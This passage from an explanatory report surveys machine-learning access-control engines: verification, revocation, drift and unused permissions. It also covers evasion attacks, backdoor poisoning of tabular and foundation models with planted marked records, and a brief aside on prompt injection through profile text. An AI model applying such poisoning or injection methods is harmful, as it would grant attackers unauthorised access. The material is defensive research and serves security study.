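The organisers set these networks, and tools did not necessarily answer every question about them. The questions about the largest network concern the neighbourhood of a single image. A question about all contractors is more like those in the last two tests, where the networks are thousands of times smaller. The access-control networks that Nobi and colleagues trained on artificial organisations have roughly 100 to 300 inputs after one-hot encoding, and many more layers than the puzzle networks.

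Verifiers usually let each encoded input vary separately, so they may consider a person who belongs to every department at once, or who is half a contractor. In the puzzle networks, about half of the structure exists only to exclude such in-between values. An access-control check would need similar constraints, or some of its counterexamples would be people who can't exist.

The tools vary in reliability. The winner, α,β-CROWN, completed 1,493 proofs and found 1,082 counterexamples in the main part of the competition, with no recorded errors. Three of the other six tools gave some answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't guarantee its proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding, which doesn't affect a rule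 that compares whole numbers and text.

Language models are well beyond what these tools can handle. Mistral 7B, the model in Zisad's engine, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGGNet16. Like other language models, it is a transformer. The competition's test for image-recognition transformers used networks of at most 76,000 parameters, which the test's designers had deliberately made small.

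### Models that are monotone by design

Developers can also build a property into a model before training it. A model is monotone in an attribute if raising that attribute, with everything else unchanged, can never lower the score. In logistic regression, developers ensure this by forbidding a negative weight for the attribute. In a tree model, the training program rejects any split that would give higher values of the attribute a lower score, and it limits later splits so that they can't reverse the order. In a ReLU network, forbidding negative weights on every connection that leads from that input to the output is enough.

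Monotonicity makes some proofs much shorter. Suppose the firm wants to prove that nobody below level 3 can write to payroll records. If the model is monotone in level, the firm only has to check people at level 2, because nobody at level 1 can score higher than an otherwise identical person at level 2. The firm can skip more checks when the model is monotone in more attributes. If five attributes have ten possible values each and the model is monotone in all of them, the firm can check the single most favourable combination instead of all 100,000.

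Monotonicity doesn't prove the original property about contractors. If a firm requires that being a contractor never raises a score, then whenever a contractor gets access, an otherwise identical permanent employee would too, but both might still get write access. The constraint is also wrong for attributes that can count for or against a request, depending on the file. For example, a model that is monotone in "finance" couldn't learn to match people with their own department's files.

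### Querying every pair

A firm that can't verify its model can still run it on every user-resource pair, of which Amazon's Kaggle records contain about 72 million. Liu and colleagues reported 0.115 seconds per decision for their random-forest engine, so checking the pairs one at a time would take about 96 days. A model that processes requests in batches, at 100,000 a second, would finish in 12 minutes.

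The result is a complete list of who can open what today, which managers need for a periodic access review. If the firm marks the contractors and the payroll files, the list will also show every contractor who can currently write to payroll records. This works for any engine, including one whose workings nobody understands.

But the list covers only people who already exist. The seven useful employee attributes in the Kaggle training data could in theory combine in about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ ways. Most of these combinations, such as a warehouse manager in a legal job family, make no sense, but nobody outside Amazon can tell which ones. Checking them all for one resource at 100,000 a second would take about 740,000 years, and it would still miss the code of the next manager the company hires.

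Random sampling can't rule out violations. If a firm tests a million randomly chosen combinations and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million break the property. Out of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ combinations, that could still leave about 7 trillion violations. An intruder who can influence the attributes also has no reason to choose them at random.

Exhaustive querying is a proof only when the list of possible requests is short and complete. The payroll model for write requests has three yes-or-no attributes, so eight queries cover everything. For a larger model, a firm can query each new combination when it first appears. If a contractor joins a company with 7,518 resources, the engine can compute all of the contractor's permissions in less than a tenth of a second, and an administrator can review any surprising ones before the contractor's first day. The firm needs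 to repeat this check for everyone each time it retrains the model, because new weights can change decisions for people whose attributes haven't changed.

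## Revoking a permission and keeping up with change

Retraining can change access that nobody meant to change, and so can a much smaller adjustment. Suppose the payroll firm's logistic regression uses a threshold of 0.25, which lets Dana change payroll records, and the firm now wants to revoke that permission.

To revoke a permission in the written policy, an administrator adds "status ≠ contractor" to Rule 2, or adds a rule that forbids Dana by name. The edit applies from the next request, and comparing the two versions shows every request whose answer changes. *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration* (2025), from the Belgian university KU Leuven, calls changing rules "relatively straightforward" and changing a learned model a substantial security challenge.

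### One revocation in a learned model

The regression consists of a starting value and three weights that apply to everyone in the firm, so it has no separate entry for Dana. To revoke her access, the firm trains the model on a new record that pairs her attributes with "deny". One training step lowers each number that contributed to her score by the learning rate times the error, which is the gap between the model's probability (0.269) and the desired answer (0). At a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value and the weights for finance, level and contractor each fall by about 0.027.

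Dana's score drops from −1 to about −1.108, which is just enough. But the scores of other people in finance drop too, and a second step, taken to be on the safe side, has a further effect:

| Person in finance | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (contractor, level 3) | 0.269 | 0.248 | 0.230 |
| Permanent, below level 3 | 0.269 | 0.259 | 0.249 |
| Permanent, level 3 or above | 0.731 | 0.715 | 0.699 |

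After two steps, the scores of permanent staff below level 3 also fall under the threshold of 0.25, so they lose write access. Perhaps they should never have had it (Rule 2 doesn't give it to them), but nobody decided to remove it. An administrator can work this out on paper with three weights, but a deep network has far more, and most of them affect most decisions.

Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues took up this problem in *Administration of Machine Learning Based Access Control*, which they presented at the ESORICS security conference in 2022. A change to a learned engine, as they frame it, involves three groups of permissions:

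- the change that the administrator requests, such as ending Dana's write access
- similar cases that the change should also reach, such as other finance contractors at level 3 or above
- all other permissions, which must stay as they are

An evaluation therefore needs to measure at least the share of intended changes that the model learned and the share of old permissions that it kept. Either is easy to maximise alone, because a model that denies every write request has learned Dana's revocation perfectly, and a model that nobody updates keeps every old permission.

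The second figure also needs to be read carefully because the third group is so large. The researchers simulated a system with about 5,000 users and 5,000 resources, or about 25 million pairs. If an update kept 99.9% of the old decisions across those pairs, it would still make about 25,000 of them wrong.

### Forgetting, replay and batches

The 2022 study updated two kinds of model. The first was a random forest, which the researchers extended with new trees trained on the change. The old trees stay unchanged and still count toward the forest's average. Suppose 100 old trees give Dana an average access probability of 0.9 and every new tree gives her 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the forest needs 81 new trees before it denies her. Those trees also affect decisions on everyone else's requests, and the next change has to outweigh an even larger forest.

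The second was a ResNet, one of the deep networks from the group's earlier work, which the researchers fine-tuned by continuing its training on a small amount of new data. A well-known weakness of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old behaviour as it learns something new, because nothing in the new data trains it to keep the old. Nobi and colleagues had warned of this when they proposed deep-learning access control, and thought lifelong-learning methods could reduce it. The researchers did find forgetting in the administration study, and tried replay as a remedy.

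Replay mixes old records into the new training data, so changing an old decision adds to the penalty. In the payroll model, the firm could replay an old grant to a permanent colleague below level 3. This pushes the starting value and the finance weight back up, so training has to lower Dana's score through the weights for level and contractor, which don't affect that colleague. But the revocation takes longer. If the first step uses both records, Dana's probability rises from 0.269 to 0.277, and the firm must keep training until her probability falls below the threshold.

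Replaying old records protects the permissions in the sample and others that resemble them, so the choice of records also matters. A permission that only one person holds, such as the payroll manager's access to the bank's payment system, may not be in the sample. If the firm replays old grants to other finance contractors, it trains the model against the change it wants.

The researchers also examined batches, in which one round of training makes several changes. If an administrator revokes ten permissions in ten separate rounds, the later rounds can partly undo the earlier ones. A single round works towards all ten targets at once, and leaves fewer rounds in which old permissions can shift. However, batching delays changes, which a firm can accept when someone has changed teams but not when an account has been stolen. An explicit policy avoids this trade-off because ten edits that don't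 conflict have the same result whether they are made together or one at a time.

### Unlearning a past decision

Researchers have also tried machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of old training records and is usually used to honour requests to delete personal data. Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen applied it to access control in *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning* (2023) and continued the work in a 2025 paper on certified unlearning.

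*A hybrid framework for effective and efficient machine unlearning* (2024) describes the main types of unlearning. Exact unlearning removes the deleted records completely. The simplest way is to retrain the model without them, but a method called SISA requires less retraining. It splits the training data among several sub-models and combines their outputs, so each record affects only one sub-model. If 20 sub-models share the data equally, deleting a record means retraining on a twentieth of it.

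Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. One version estimates how far the deleted records had moved the weights and reverses that movement:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹g

Here *g* is the slope of the training penalty on the deleted records, and *H* describes how the penalty on the remaining records curves around the current weights. Certified unlearning adds a statistical guarantee that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model that never had the deleted records. For any set of possible models, the probability of producing a model in that set differs between unlearning and retraining without those records by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, a difference of roughly 10%.

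The 2025 paper evaluates exact and approximate unlearning on real-world data and reports that unlearning is effective and secure both for returning to a previous policy and for correcting misbehaviour. Unlearning suits these tasks well because the firm knows which records to remove, such as 50 wrong approvals that someone added to the training data last month.

Dana's case is different because her access may not depend on any record of her own. If the model grants her request based on records of 200 similar people, deleting her record will barely change her score. Unlearning only removes information, so the firm has to give the model new information to deny her access.

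Unlearning has a mixed record outside access control. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) concludes that current methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. Access-control datasets, such as Amazon's Kaggle set, are often small enough that full retraining is practical. A firm with such a dataset could correct the records and retrain from scratch, but it would still have to check what else had changed.

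### Three sources of drift

Somebody has to request a revocation, but a decision engine can become wrong without anyone changing it. *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (2019) defines model drift as a progressive increase in the discrepancy between a model and what it represents. In access control, this discrepancy has at least three sources, and a check that finds one can miss the others.

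The organisation can change. It hires people, opens offices and buys software, so the engine receives requests unlike those in its training data. This is the easiest kind of change to detect because the organisation doesn't need to know the correct decisions. It can count how many requests contain a manager, department or resource code that the training data lacked, or compare this month's mix of requests with last year's. A sharp rise in unfamiliar codes makes the old test results a less reliable guide to the engine's accuracy, though its decisions may still be correct.

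The intended policy can change while the requests stay the same. Suppose the head of finance decides in June that contractors may no longer change payroll records. Dana's request in July has the same attributes as her request in May, so a monitor that looks only at attributes will find nothing unusual. Someone has to review a sample of recent requests under the new policy and compare those decisions with the engine's. If the new policy makes 2% of grants wrong, a random sample of 150 grants has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong grant.

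The third source is the model's own output. Many firms would retrain an engine on its latest log, but after the first year that log consists largely of the engine's decisions. Suppose managers had granted 27 of 100 requests from contractors like Dana. With a threshold of 0.25, the engine grants the next 100 such requests. The log now contains 127 grants out of 200, and a model trained on it will give these contractors a probability of about 0.64. They would still get in if the firm then raised the threshold to 0.5. Had the threshold been 0.5 from the start, the engine would have denied the second hundred requests, and the probability would have fallen to about 0.14. In both cases the probability moves toward the engine's earlier decisions without any new evidence of what the managers want.

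Ordinary accuracy figures can't reveal this loop, because they compare the model's decisions with labels the model itself produced. The log has to record whether a person or the model made each decision, and the firm needs people to regularly make some decisions without seeing the model's answer.

*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. It describes a program that watches a web application's traffic from outside and learns who may do what to which object. The program looks for cases where the application fails to check permission, such as when a customer changes the order number in a web address and gets someone else's order. If it treated every successful response as proof of permission, it would wrongly learn from one successful attack that the attacker was entitled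 to the order.

The program therefore treats new evidence as provisional until independent evidence confirms it, and quarantines anything suspicious. Its confidence in a permission declines over time. Permissions can expire, and an administrator can revoke them or roll them back. In a test with 64,400 artificial requests, no unauthorised permission entered the learned record. When the researchers removed either the quarantine or the requirement for independent evidence, the contamination rate rose to 100%.

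The program caught every attack but also flagged about 34% of legitimate requests. Its F1 score of 0.566 implies that only about four in ten flagged requests were attacks. It might help an investigator, but if it made the access decisions, it would stop far too many people from working.

### Why the test data should come later

A developer usually tests a model on a random fifth or third of the records, which hides how the model handles change in the organisation. Suppose the payroll firm opens an office in October, with a new manager and 40 new employees. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the year's records, about four-fifths of the new office's requests go into the training data, so the model has already learned the manager's code before the test. Training on January to September and testing on October to December instead shows how the model handles a manager it has never encountered,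 as it will have to in use.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that a random split and a split by date measure different things, and that a study of future performance needs the split by date. In another area of security, *AndroTruth* (2025) found that two Android malware classifiers did substantially worse on samples from later years than in a random five-way test.

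The choice of train-test split can also change which method appears best. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight timestamped industrial datasets on topics such as loan defaults and delivery times. Methods ranked differently when the data was split by date rather than at random, and XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, had a smaller lead. The researchers also reviewed 100 datasets from existing benchmarks. Of those without other faults, 53 might contain drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it.

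Amazon's Kaggle records are undated, so they don't allow this kind of test either, but the older Amazon dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository has a history file that can be split by date. A researcher could train a model on the permissions people held at one date and test it on later changes, including revocations. This would still not fully test an access engine, because the file records access gained or lost but not refused requests.

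A more thorough test might follow the approach in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which trains a model on loans issued through 2009 and tests it on each year from 2010 to 2018. One of its strategies retrains the model every year on the previous three years of data. An access engine could follow the same schedule, but a three-year window would drop the only evidence for a permission that someone last requested four years ago.

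The final test needs a split by date, but earlier steps may not. Developers hold back some training records to tune the model, and *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that holding back the newest records generally gave worse results than holding back a random selection. One likely reason is that the model then trains only on older data.

A split by date can also reveal a change in intended policy, provided that people made the later decisions under the new policy. If the engine labelled the October records itself, the test will only measure whether the new model agrees with the old one, so it can't reveal the feedback loop.

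### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Explicit policies also become outdated, because people leave, projects end and software changes while the rules and permissions stay the same. BetaNews' *43 percent of cloud identities are abandoned and unused* (2021) reports a finding by the security company Varonis that three out of four cloud identities belonging to external contractors like Dana stayed active after the contractors had left.

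The best recent measurement comes from *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), which studied 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. A program read each application's code to work out which permissions it needed, then compared them with those in its written policy. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

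That average comes from fewer than half of the applications, since the rest had no excess at all. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions in one line. A single wildcard for Amazon's file-storage service grants 106 actions. Small policies can also grant too much. In one task-management program, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, though each function needed only one. As a result, the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

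Companies that sell security products report even more striking figures. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), a joint analysis with the authorisation company Oso, covered 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. In most applications, only 4% of workers did anything over 90 days, and those workers used 17% of their permissions. If all workers held about the same number of permissions, fewer than 1% were in use, so the 96% in the title seems to be the share of workers who were inactive. Microsoft's older *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that 1% of cloud permissions were in use.

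These rates depend heavily on how investigators count. FireMon's *58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* (2026) found that 69% of firewall rules, which state what traffic may enter or leave a network, were unused. A year earlier, *60% of firewalls fail initial compliance checks, says study* (Harme, 2025) reported FireMon's finding that about 30% of rules were never used. The difference is more likely to come from a change in the definition, the period or the mix of customers than from companies abandoning so many rules in a year. Both figures still show that many rules go unused, and FireMon's newer data help to explain why, since 45% of the rules had no owner or no documentation.

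An administrator who finds such a rule has a good reason to leave it alone. If the rule is still needed, deleting it will stop somebody's work, and the administrator will get the blame. An unused permission causes no visible trouble until an intruder finds it. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) describes the same fear among administrators who have to tighten security settings. Two municipalities in southern Germany had a guide to the settings they should use, but their systems followed only 12% and 35% of it.

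The fear is sometimes justified. If the payroll firm adds the rule that lets external accountants correct payroll records at year-end, a 90-day review in June will find it unused, but deleting it will stop the accountants from making corrections in December. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, advises customers to disable an unused rule first and delete it only after a reasonable period, because they may have overlooked quarterly or annual events.

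Temporary exceptions are easier to handle if they include an end date that the engine enforces. *The SFS Summer Research Study at UMBC* (2018) reports that the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used to process firewall exceptions by hand, which made them difficult to audit and to end on time. The university replaced the procedure with an automatic tool, even though staff had typically exempted fewer than 200 machines.

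Old credentials show that the problem persists. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of organisations, found that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For comparable accounts on Google's cloud, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. On Microsoft's cloud it fell after 2024, to about 13%, so the increase isn't inevitable. A key proves identity and isn't itself a permission, but anyone who steals an old key that still works can use whatever permissions its owner has.

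### Stale rules and unexpected changes

A stale rule keeps granting the same access until someone edits it. The figures for unused permissions show that this is a serious failure, but an administrator can look for it. The rule has a text and perhaps an owner, and a log can show when it last granted a request. Removing the rule affects only the requests it covers.

Sometimes a firm's cloud provider edits its policies. Many AWS customers, for example, use ready-made policies that AWS maintains. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS updated a policy for its support service and accidentally let the service read stored files, when it was supposed to see only information about them. The update changed customers' access rules without any action on their part, but anyone comparing the two versions of the policy could find the added line.

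Retraining can remove an outdated permission without anyone having to find and delete an old rule, as they would with a written policy. If recent records show managers refusing contractors, for example, the next model may start refusing them too. But if the records contain only the old approvals, the model will keep the outdated permission, just as a neglected policy would.

Retraining has a particular problem: it can change decisions on any request. Two models that are each 98% accurate on the same requests can disagree on up to 4% of them. Replacing one with the other can therefore leave accuracy unchanged while some people lose access they need and others gain access they shouldn't have.

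Before switching models, the firm can run the old and new ones on every current user-resource pair and list the decisions that differ. With the 72 million pairs in Amazon's Kaggle records, a change in 0.1% of decisions would produce a list of 72,000. Reading it at ten seconds per decision would take 200 hours. A sensible administrator would review new grants to sensitive resources such as payroll first, and keep the old model running until somebody had approved them.

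## Manipulated attributes and manipulated training records

Outdated rules and careless updates cause accidental errors, but people can also cause errors deliberately. In an evasion attack, someone alters the attributes of a request so that the engine grants access it should deny. In a poisoning attack, someone alters the records a model learns from, which can cause it to make wrong decisions months later.

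### Attributes a user can edit

An engine normally looks up attributes in the organisation's own databases, so Dana can't simply claim to be a permanent employee. But some attributes come from people with an interest in the outcome, or from their devices. Employees may edit parts of their own profiles, a laptop may report its own location, and a file's owner may choose its label.

Under an explicit policy, forging an attribute helps a user gain access only if a rule checks that attribute. The repaired Rule 2 checks department, level and status. If Dana could change her status to "permanent", the engine would let her write to payroll records. Changing her office location would not give her that access, and the firm can confirm this by reading the rule.

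A learned model may respond to any attribute it receives. Suppose the firm retrains its logistic regression with office location as a fourth input. Most people who change payroll records work in the north office, so the model learns to add 1.5 for that office. If Dana lists the north office in her profile, her score rises from −1 to 0.5, a probability of 0.62, and the engine grants her request even at a threshold of 0.5. Nobody decided that location should matter, so probably nobody protects that field. (If the engine is a language model, text in a profile could even act as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.)

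Removing an attribute can be as effective as forging one. Nobi and colleagues call this an attribute-hiding attack in their deep-learning paper and leave open whether their networks could withstand it. The payroll regression is vulnerable to it. If Dana's status is missing and the model treats the missing value as zero, the penalty for contractors no longer applies and her score rises to +1.

Explicit policies share this weakness wherever they rely on prohibitions. A rule that grants access to finance staff won't match a request with no department, so the engine denies it. But a prohibition can fail to apply when an attribute is missing, as the Cedar rule against contractors would if Dana's record had no status. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured the problem on an artificial policy, with a fixed list of prohibitions overriding a learned model. When attributes were missing, the list missed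 59.8% of the requests it should have blocked. The model denied most of these, so the system granted only 2.8% of the forbidden requests. A model under an attacker's control could have granted all 59.8%.

### An attack on simulated access-control networks

Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu tested evasion in *Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning Based Access Control* (2022). According to the 2025 review by Nobi and colleagues, minor changes to user and resource attributes in their simulated systems could make a deep network grant unauthorised access.

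An attacker who can change every attribute can make a request identical to one that the engine grants, which would defeat any written policy too. An attack that needs only minor changes is more worrying, because the attacker may not need control of the whole record.

The review also reports that constraints specific to access control can partly mitigate such attacks. The strictest constraint prevents an attacker from changing an attribute at all. For example, an employee who can't write to the human-resources database can't change their own job level. But protecting some attributes achieves little if changing the others is enough to alter the decision.

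The 2025 review, which covers work up to the end of 2024, found no other research on such attacks in access control. Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues have since attacked five kinds of deep-learning model without using knowledge of their internal workings (*Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, 2026). They used both artificial and real data and report general vulnerabilities across the models.

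### How much the attacker has to know

Critics object that many attack studies assume knowledge a real attacker would struggle to get. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows how the model works and makes cover requests to hide a target request. When the attacker had the complete access log, the cover requests always escaped detection and the target request escaped 77% of the time. With only part of the log, the rates fell to 25% for the cover requests and 70% for the target request.

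Even that partial log contained nearly 25,000 requests from a single week. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the log and the model, but could probably bypass the model. Eykholt and colleagues also cite a study of phishing websites in which the attackers blurred and cropped images and misspelled words, and used none of the published techniques.

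The usual reply is that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Some incidents that Eykholt and colleagues describe support this principle. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, left source code and credentials on a publicly accessible server. Proofpoint, an email-security company, included its model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails, and researchers used those outputs to train a copy and find ways past the original. A firm can replace a leaked password in minutes, but replacing a leaked model means retraining it, and the new model may have many of the same weaknesses.

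An attacker may not need a leak. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that separate harmless network traffic from malicious traffic. The researchers used each model's output probabilities to train an imitation, then used the imitation to design changes to the traffic records. On one dataset, the largest changes reversed 65% of the decisions that XGBoost had got right, while random changes within the same limits reversed 26%. But the researchers let the attack alter every attribute, and some of the altered records may not correspond to traffic that any computer could send.

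A sensible test would therefore assume that the attacker knows the model but can change only those attributes that a real attacker could. Assuming knowledge of the model adds little effort and covers the case where the model leaks. The firm can check which attributes an attacker could change.

### Planted training records

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from outside access control. Nassiri and colleagues also studied two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. They gave each model 2,000 labelled records to base its predictions on and tampered with some of them. The most effective attack, a backdoor, used planted records with a marker and a false "harmless" label to try to make the model accept any malicious traffic with the same marker.

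| Tampering | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 records with a marker and a false label | models accepted 96% to 100% of marked malicious traffic |
| False labels without a marker, at the 20% level | accuracy about 99% for TabPFN-2.5 and 87% to 88% for TabICL |
| Up to 20% genuine, correctly labelled records, chosen to be hard to classify | no consistent effect |

The backdoor barely changed accuracy on ordinary traffic, so a routine test would not have revealed it. One version of the marker would have been easy to find by checking individual values, because it set some attributes ten standard deviations above their average. But access-control attributes are mostly codes, and an unusual combination of valid codes would pass any such check.

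In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in tables that mix numbers and categories, which makes their data more like access records. Across five datasets and four models, the attack's success rate was close to 100% in most cases. It also worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service. Two of four published defences detected none of the attacks, and the other two failed more than three-quarters of the time. However, Tajalli and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the training data.

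Models built from decision trees are vulnerable too. Tajalli and colleagues successfully attacked XGBoost. In the experiment by Nassiri and colleagues, XGBoost accepted none of the marked traffic, but this is not evidence of resistance because they had trained it on clean records as a control. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used small images, a random forest was the most accurate model on clean data, but the backdoor still worked every time on handwritten digits.

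To plant such records in an access-control system, an outsider would have to break into the training data, but managers add to it whenever they approve a request. Ten records in 2,000 is 0.5%, which would be 164 rows of Amazon's Kaggle training data. The average manager code appears in fewer than eight rows of that dataset. If the attack depends on the share of planted records, a dishonest manager would probably need accomplices or a very large team, but one manager might succeed alone if ten records are enough whatever the size of the dataset. None of these experiments used access-control records, so they can't show which is true for access control.

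Editing an explicit policy is easier for an attacker than planting training records, because a single rule that lets Dana write to payroll records works immediately and every time. But the rule is also easier to catch and remove. A reviewer can read it, comparing the old and new policies shows every request it affects, and deleting it undoes the change. Planted records look like ordinary approvals, so the firm has to find them among thousands of others. It then usually has to retrain the model, since current unlearning methods are unreliable at removing the effects of poisoned records. A tabular foundation model is easier to repair, because the firm can stop giving it the bad records.

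A readable policy has no advantage if nobody reads it. Many of the firewall rules in FireMon's data had no owner or no documentation, and a planted rule could go unnoticed among them for years. Policy mining gives the firm another chance to catch the attack. Planted records may lead the algorithm to produce a bad rule, but an administrator can reject it before it reaches the engine.

### Defences and their costs

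The most dependable defence against evasion is to control where attributes come from. If only human resources can set a person's status, and the engine reads it directly from the human resources database, Dana can't forge it with either kind of engine. The engine should also deny a request when a required attribute is missing. This causes some false denials when records are incomplete, but it stops anyone from gaining access by hiding an attribute.

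A firm can also leave out attributes it can't trust. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati withheld six attributes that users could fake from every learned model in their artificial test. The guarantee is as strong as a rule's, because a model can't respond to an input it never receives. The cost is accuracy, since untrusted attributes may still be informative. Take 100 requests that are identical except for the office:

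| Office | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| North | 55 | 5 |
| South | 5 | 35 |

An engine that takes the office as an input can match 90 of the 100 decisions by granting requests from the north office and denying the rest. Without that input, a fixed function can match at most 60, by granting every request.

Before removing an input, the firm can measure how much harm that input could do. If employees can edit two attributes with 50 possible values each, every person has 2,500 possible profiles. Testing every profile of 10,000 employees against ten sensitive resources would take 250 million requests, or about 42 minutes for a model that handles 100,000 a second. The results would show every employee who could gain access by editing their own profile.

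Researchers more often recommend adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples with the correct labels to the training data. Nobi and colleagues suggest it for access control in their deep-learning paper. Eykholt and colleagues measured its effect on an image classifier:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 93% | 83% |
| Accuracy under attack, attacker knows the model | 2% | 52% |
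| Accuracy under attack, attacker sees only outputs | 43% | 81% |

The gain is large, but an attacker who knew the model still fooled it about half the time, and an access engine that lost ten percentage points of accuracy on ordinary requests would make many more errors. The method also suits images better than access requests. Adding a little noise to a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but changing Dana's status from contractor to permanent may change the correct decision. Developers would have to specify which changes the model should ignore, and if they know an attribute is that untrustworthy, they could remove it or secure its source.

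Defending the training records is harder. Eykholt and colleagues point out that filters that remove suspicious records can make a model less accurate for small groups. In access control, a filter might well discard the only record of the payroll manager's access to the bank's payment system because it looks unlike the other records. Eykholt and colleagues also describe a 2022 method that traces an attack back to the planted data after it happens. The firm can make this tracing easier by recording who approved each request in the training data.

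Limits on repeated requests are meant to stop attackers from finding a successful change by trial and error. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues, an attacker who saw only a model's outputs needed 63 to 72 queries on average. A detector that compared each query with the previous 50 stopped 87 of 100 such attacks on an adversarially trained model. Attackers can get around such detectors by spreading out their attempts or using several accounts, though the delay gives the firm more time to respond. The detector can't help if the attacker has a copy of the model to practise on.

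The engine can also make each query less useful by returning only a grant or a denial, without the probability that Nassiri and colleagues used to train their imitations. This conflicts with explaining denials. A tool such as *EXTree* finds a change that would turn a denial into a grant, which an employee could use either to correct a mistake or to learn what to forge. The firm could send the full explanation to an administrator and give the employee only a reference number.

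A detector of repeated requests would need different settings for access control. The one that Eykholt and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 photographs and voice commands, but these all differed from one another. Legitimate access requests can be nearly identical, as when a payroll clerk opens forty files in a morning. Changes in a person's attributes between requests would be a more useful warning sign, because few employees have a reason to change their office location repeatedly within an hour.

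## Language models that grant permissions to apps and AI agents

The engines described so far make decisions for an organisation, which has logs of past requests or administrators who can write rules. A person who installs a phone app usually has neither, so the phone asks them about each permission. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, create far more requests. A developer using one can face hundreds of permission prompts in a day.

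Language models can decide permission requests from a few sentences of instructions, without training on thousands of past decisions. They can also consider facts that nobody has turned into attributes, such as what the user was doing when an app requested camera access. But few people say exactly what they would allow, and some of the text a model reads may come from an attacker.

### Predicting a phone user's choices

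Phone permissions are a convenient test because most people have dealt with them. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to write a privacy statement, a short description of what they are willing to share. The participants then made 14,682 decisions to grant or deny 14 popular apps access to the camera, microphone, location, contacts, calendar and photos. Some requests came with a scenario, such as a user pressing the button to phone a driver, while others named only the app and the resource.

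Six language models, all now old, decided the same requests without any privacy statement. They agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the 111 different requests. They agreed with individuals less often, because participants made different decisions about the same request. GPT-4o matched 66% of individual decisions, while denying every request would have matched 56%.

Adding each participant's privacy statement raised GPT-4o's agreement with participants only to 70%. Changes for individuals ranged from a rise of 55 percentage points to a fall of 33, and agreement after personalisation ranged from 22% to 100%. The participants with the largest rises tended to have strong views and act on them, such as those who grant apps whatever they request. Many of those for whom agreement fell had acted in ways that contradicted their statements.

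However, a person's first choice isn't always the right standard. Six of the requests had no good justification, for instance because they were unrelated to what the app was doing at the time. Participants denied these only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek's model denied only three.

Groschupp and colleagues therefore showed participants some of the personalised model's decisions, with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. In 611 of these cases, the model and the participant had made opposite decisions about whether to grant access. Participants preferred the model's choice in 49% of them, rejected it in 42% and were unsure about the rest. They accepted about 60% of the decisions in which the model had been stricter than they were, but only 27% of those in which it had been more lenient. The model's reasons may simply have persuaded participants,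 as the researchers acknowledge, even if those reasons were not what produced its decisions.

A model could also leave doubtful cases to the user. Groschupp and colleagues describe a setting at which GPT-4o needs 100% confidence to grant a request but only 50% to deny one. It then decides 64% of requests and never grants one that the user had denied. This result is not very impressive, because the study's other figures imply that about 64% of the model's decisions were denials anyway, so it must have granted almost nothing by itself. About 30% of its automatic decisions refused access that the user had allowed.

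### Sharing personal data with an agent

An agent that books a flight may need a name and date of birth, and the booking service may also ask for a passport number. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant to handle such requests. For each item of data, participants could tell the assistant to share always, share once, refuse once or never share.

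The researchers then tried to predict the "always" and "never" answers. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini the person's age group, education, gender, attitude to privacy and previous decisions. They also gave it the output of collaborative filtering, a method used in shopping recommendations that predicts a person's decisions from those of people who made similar choices in the past.

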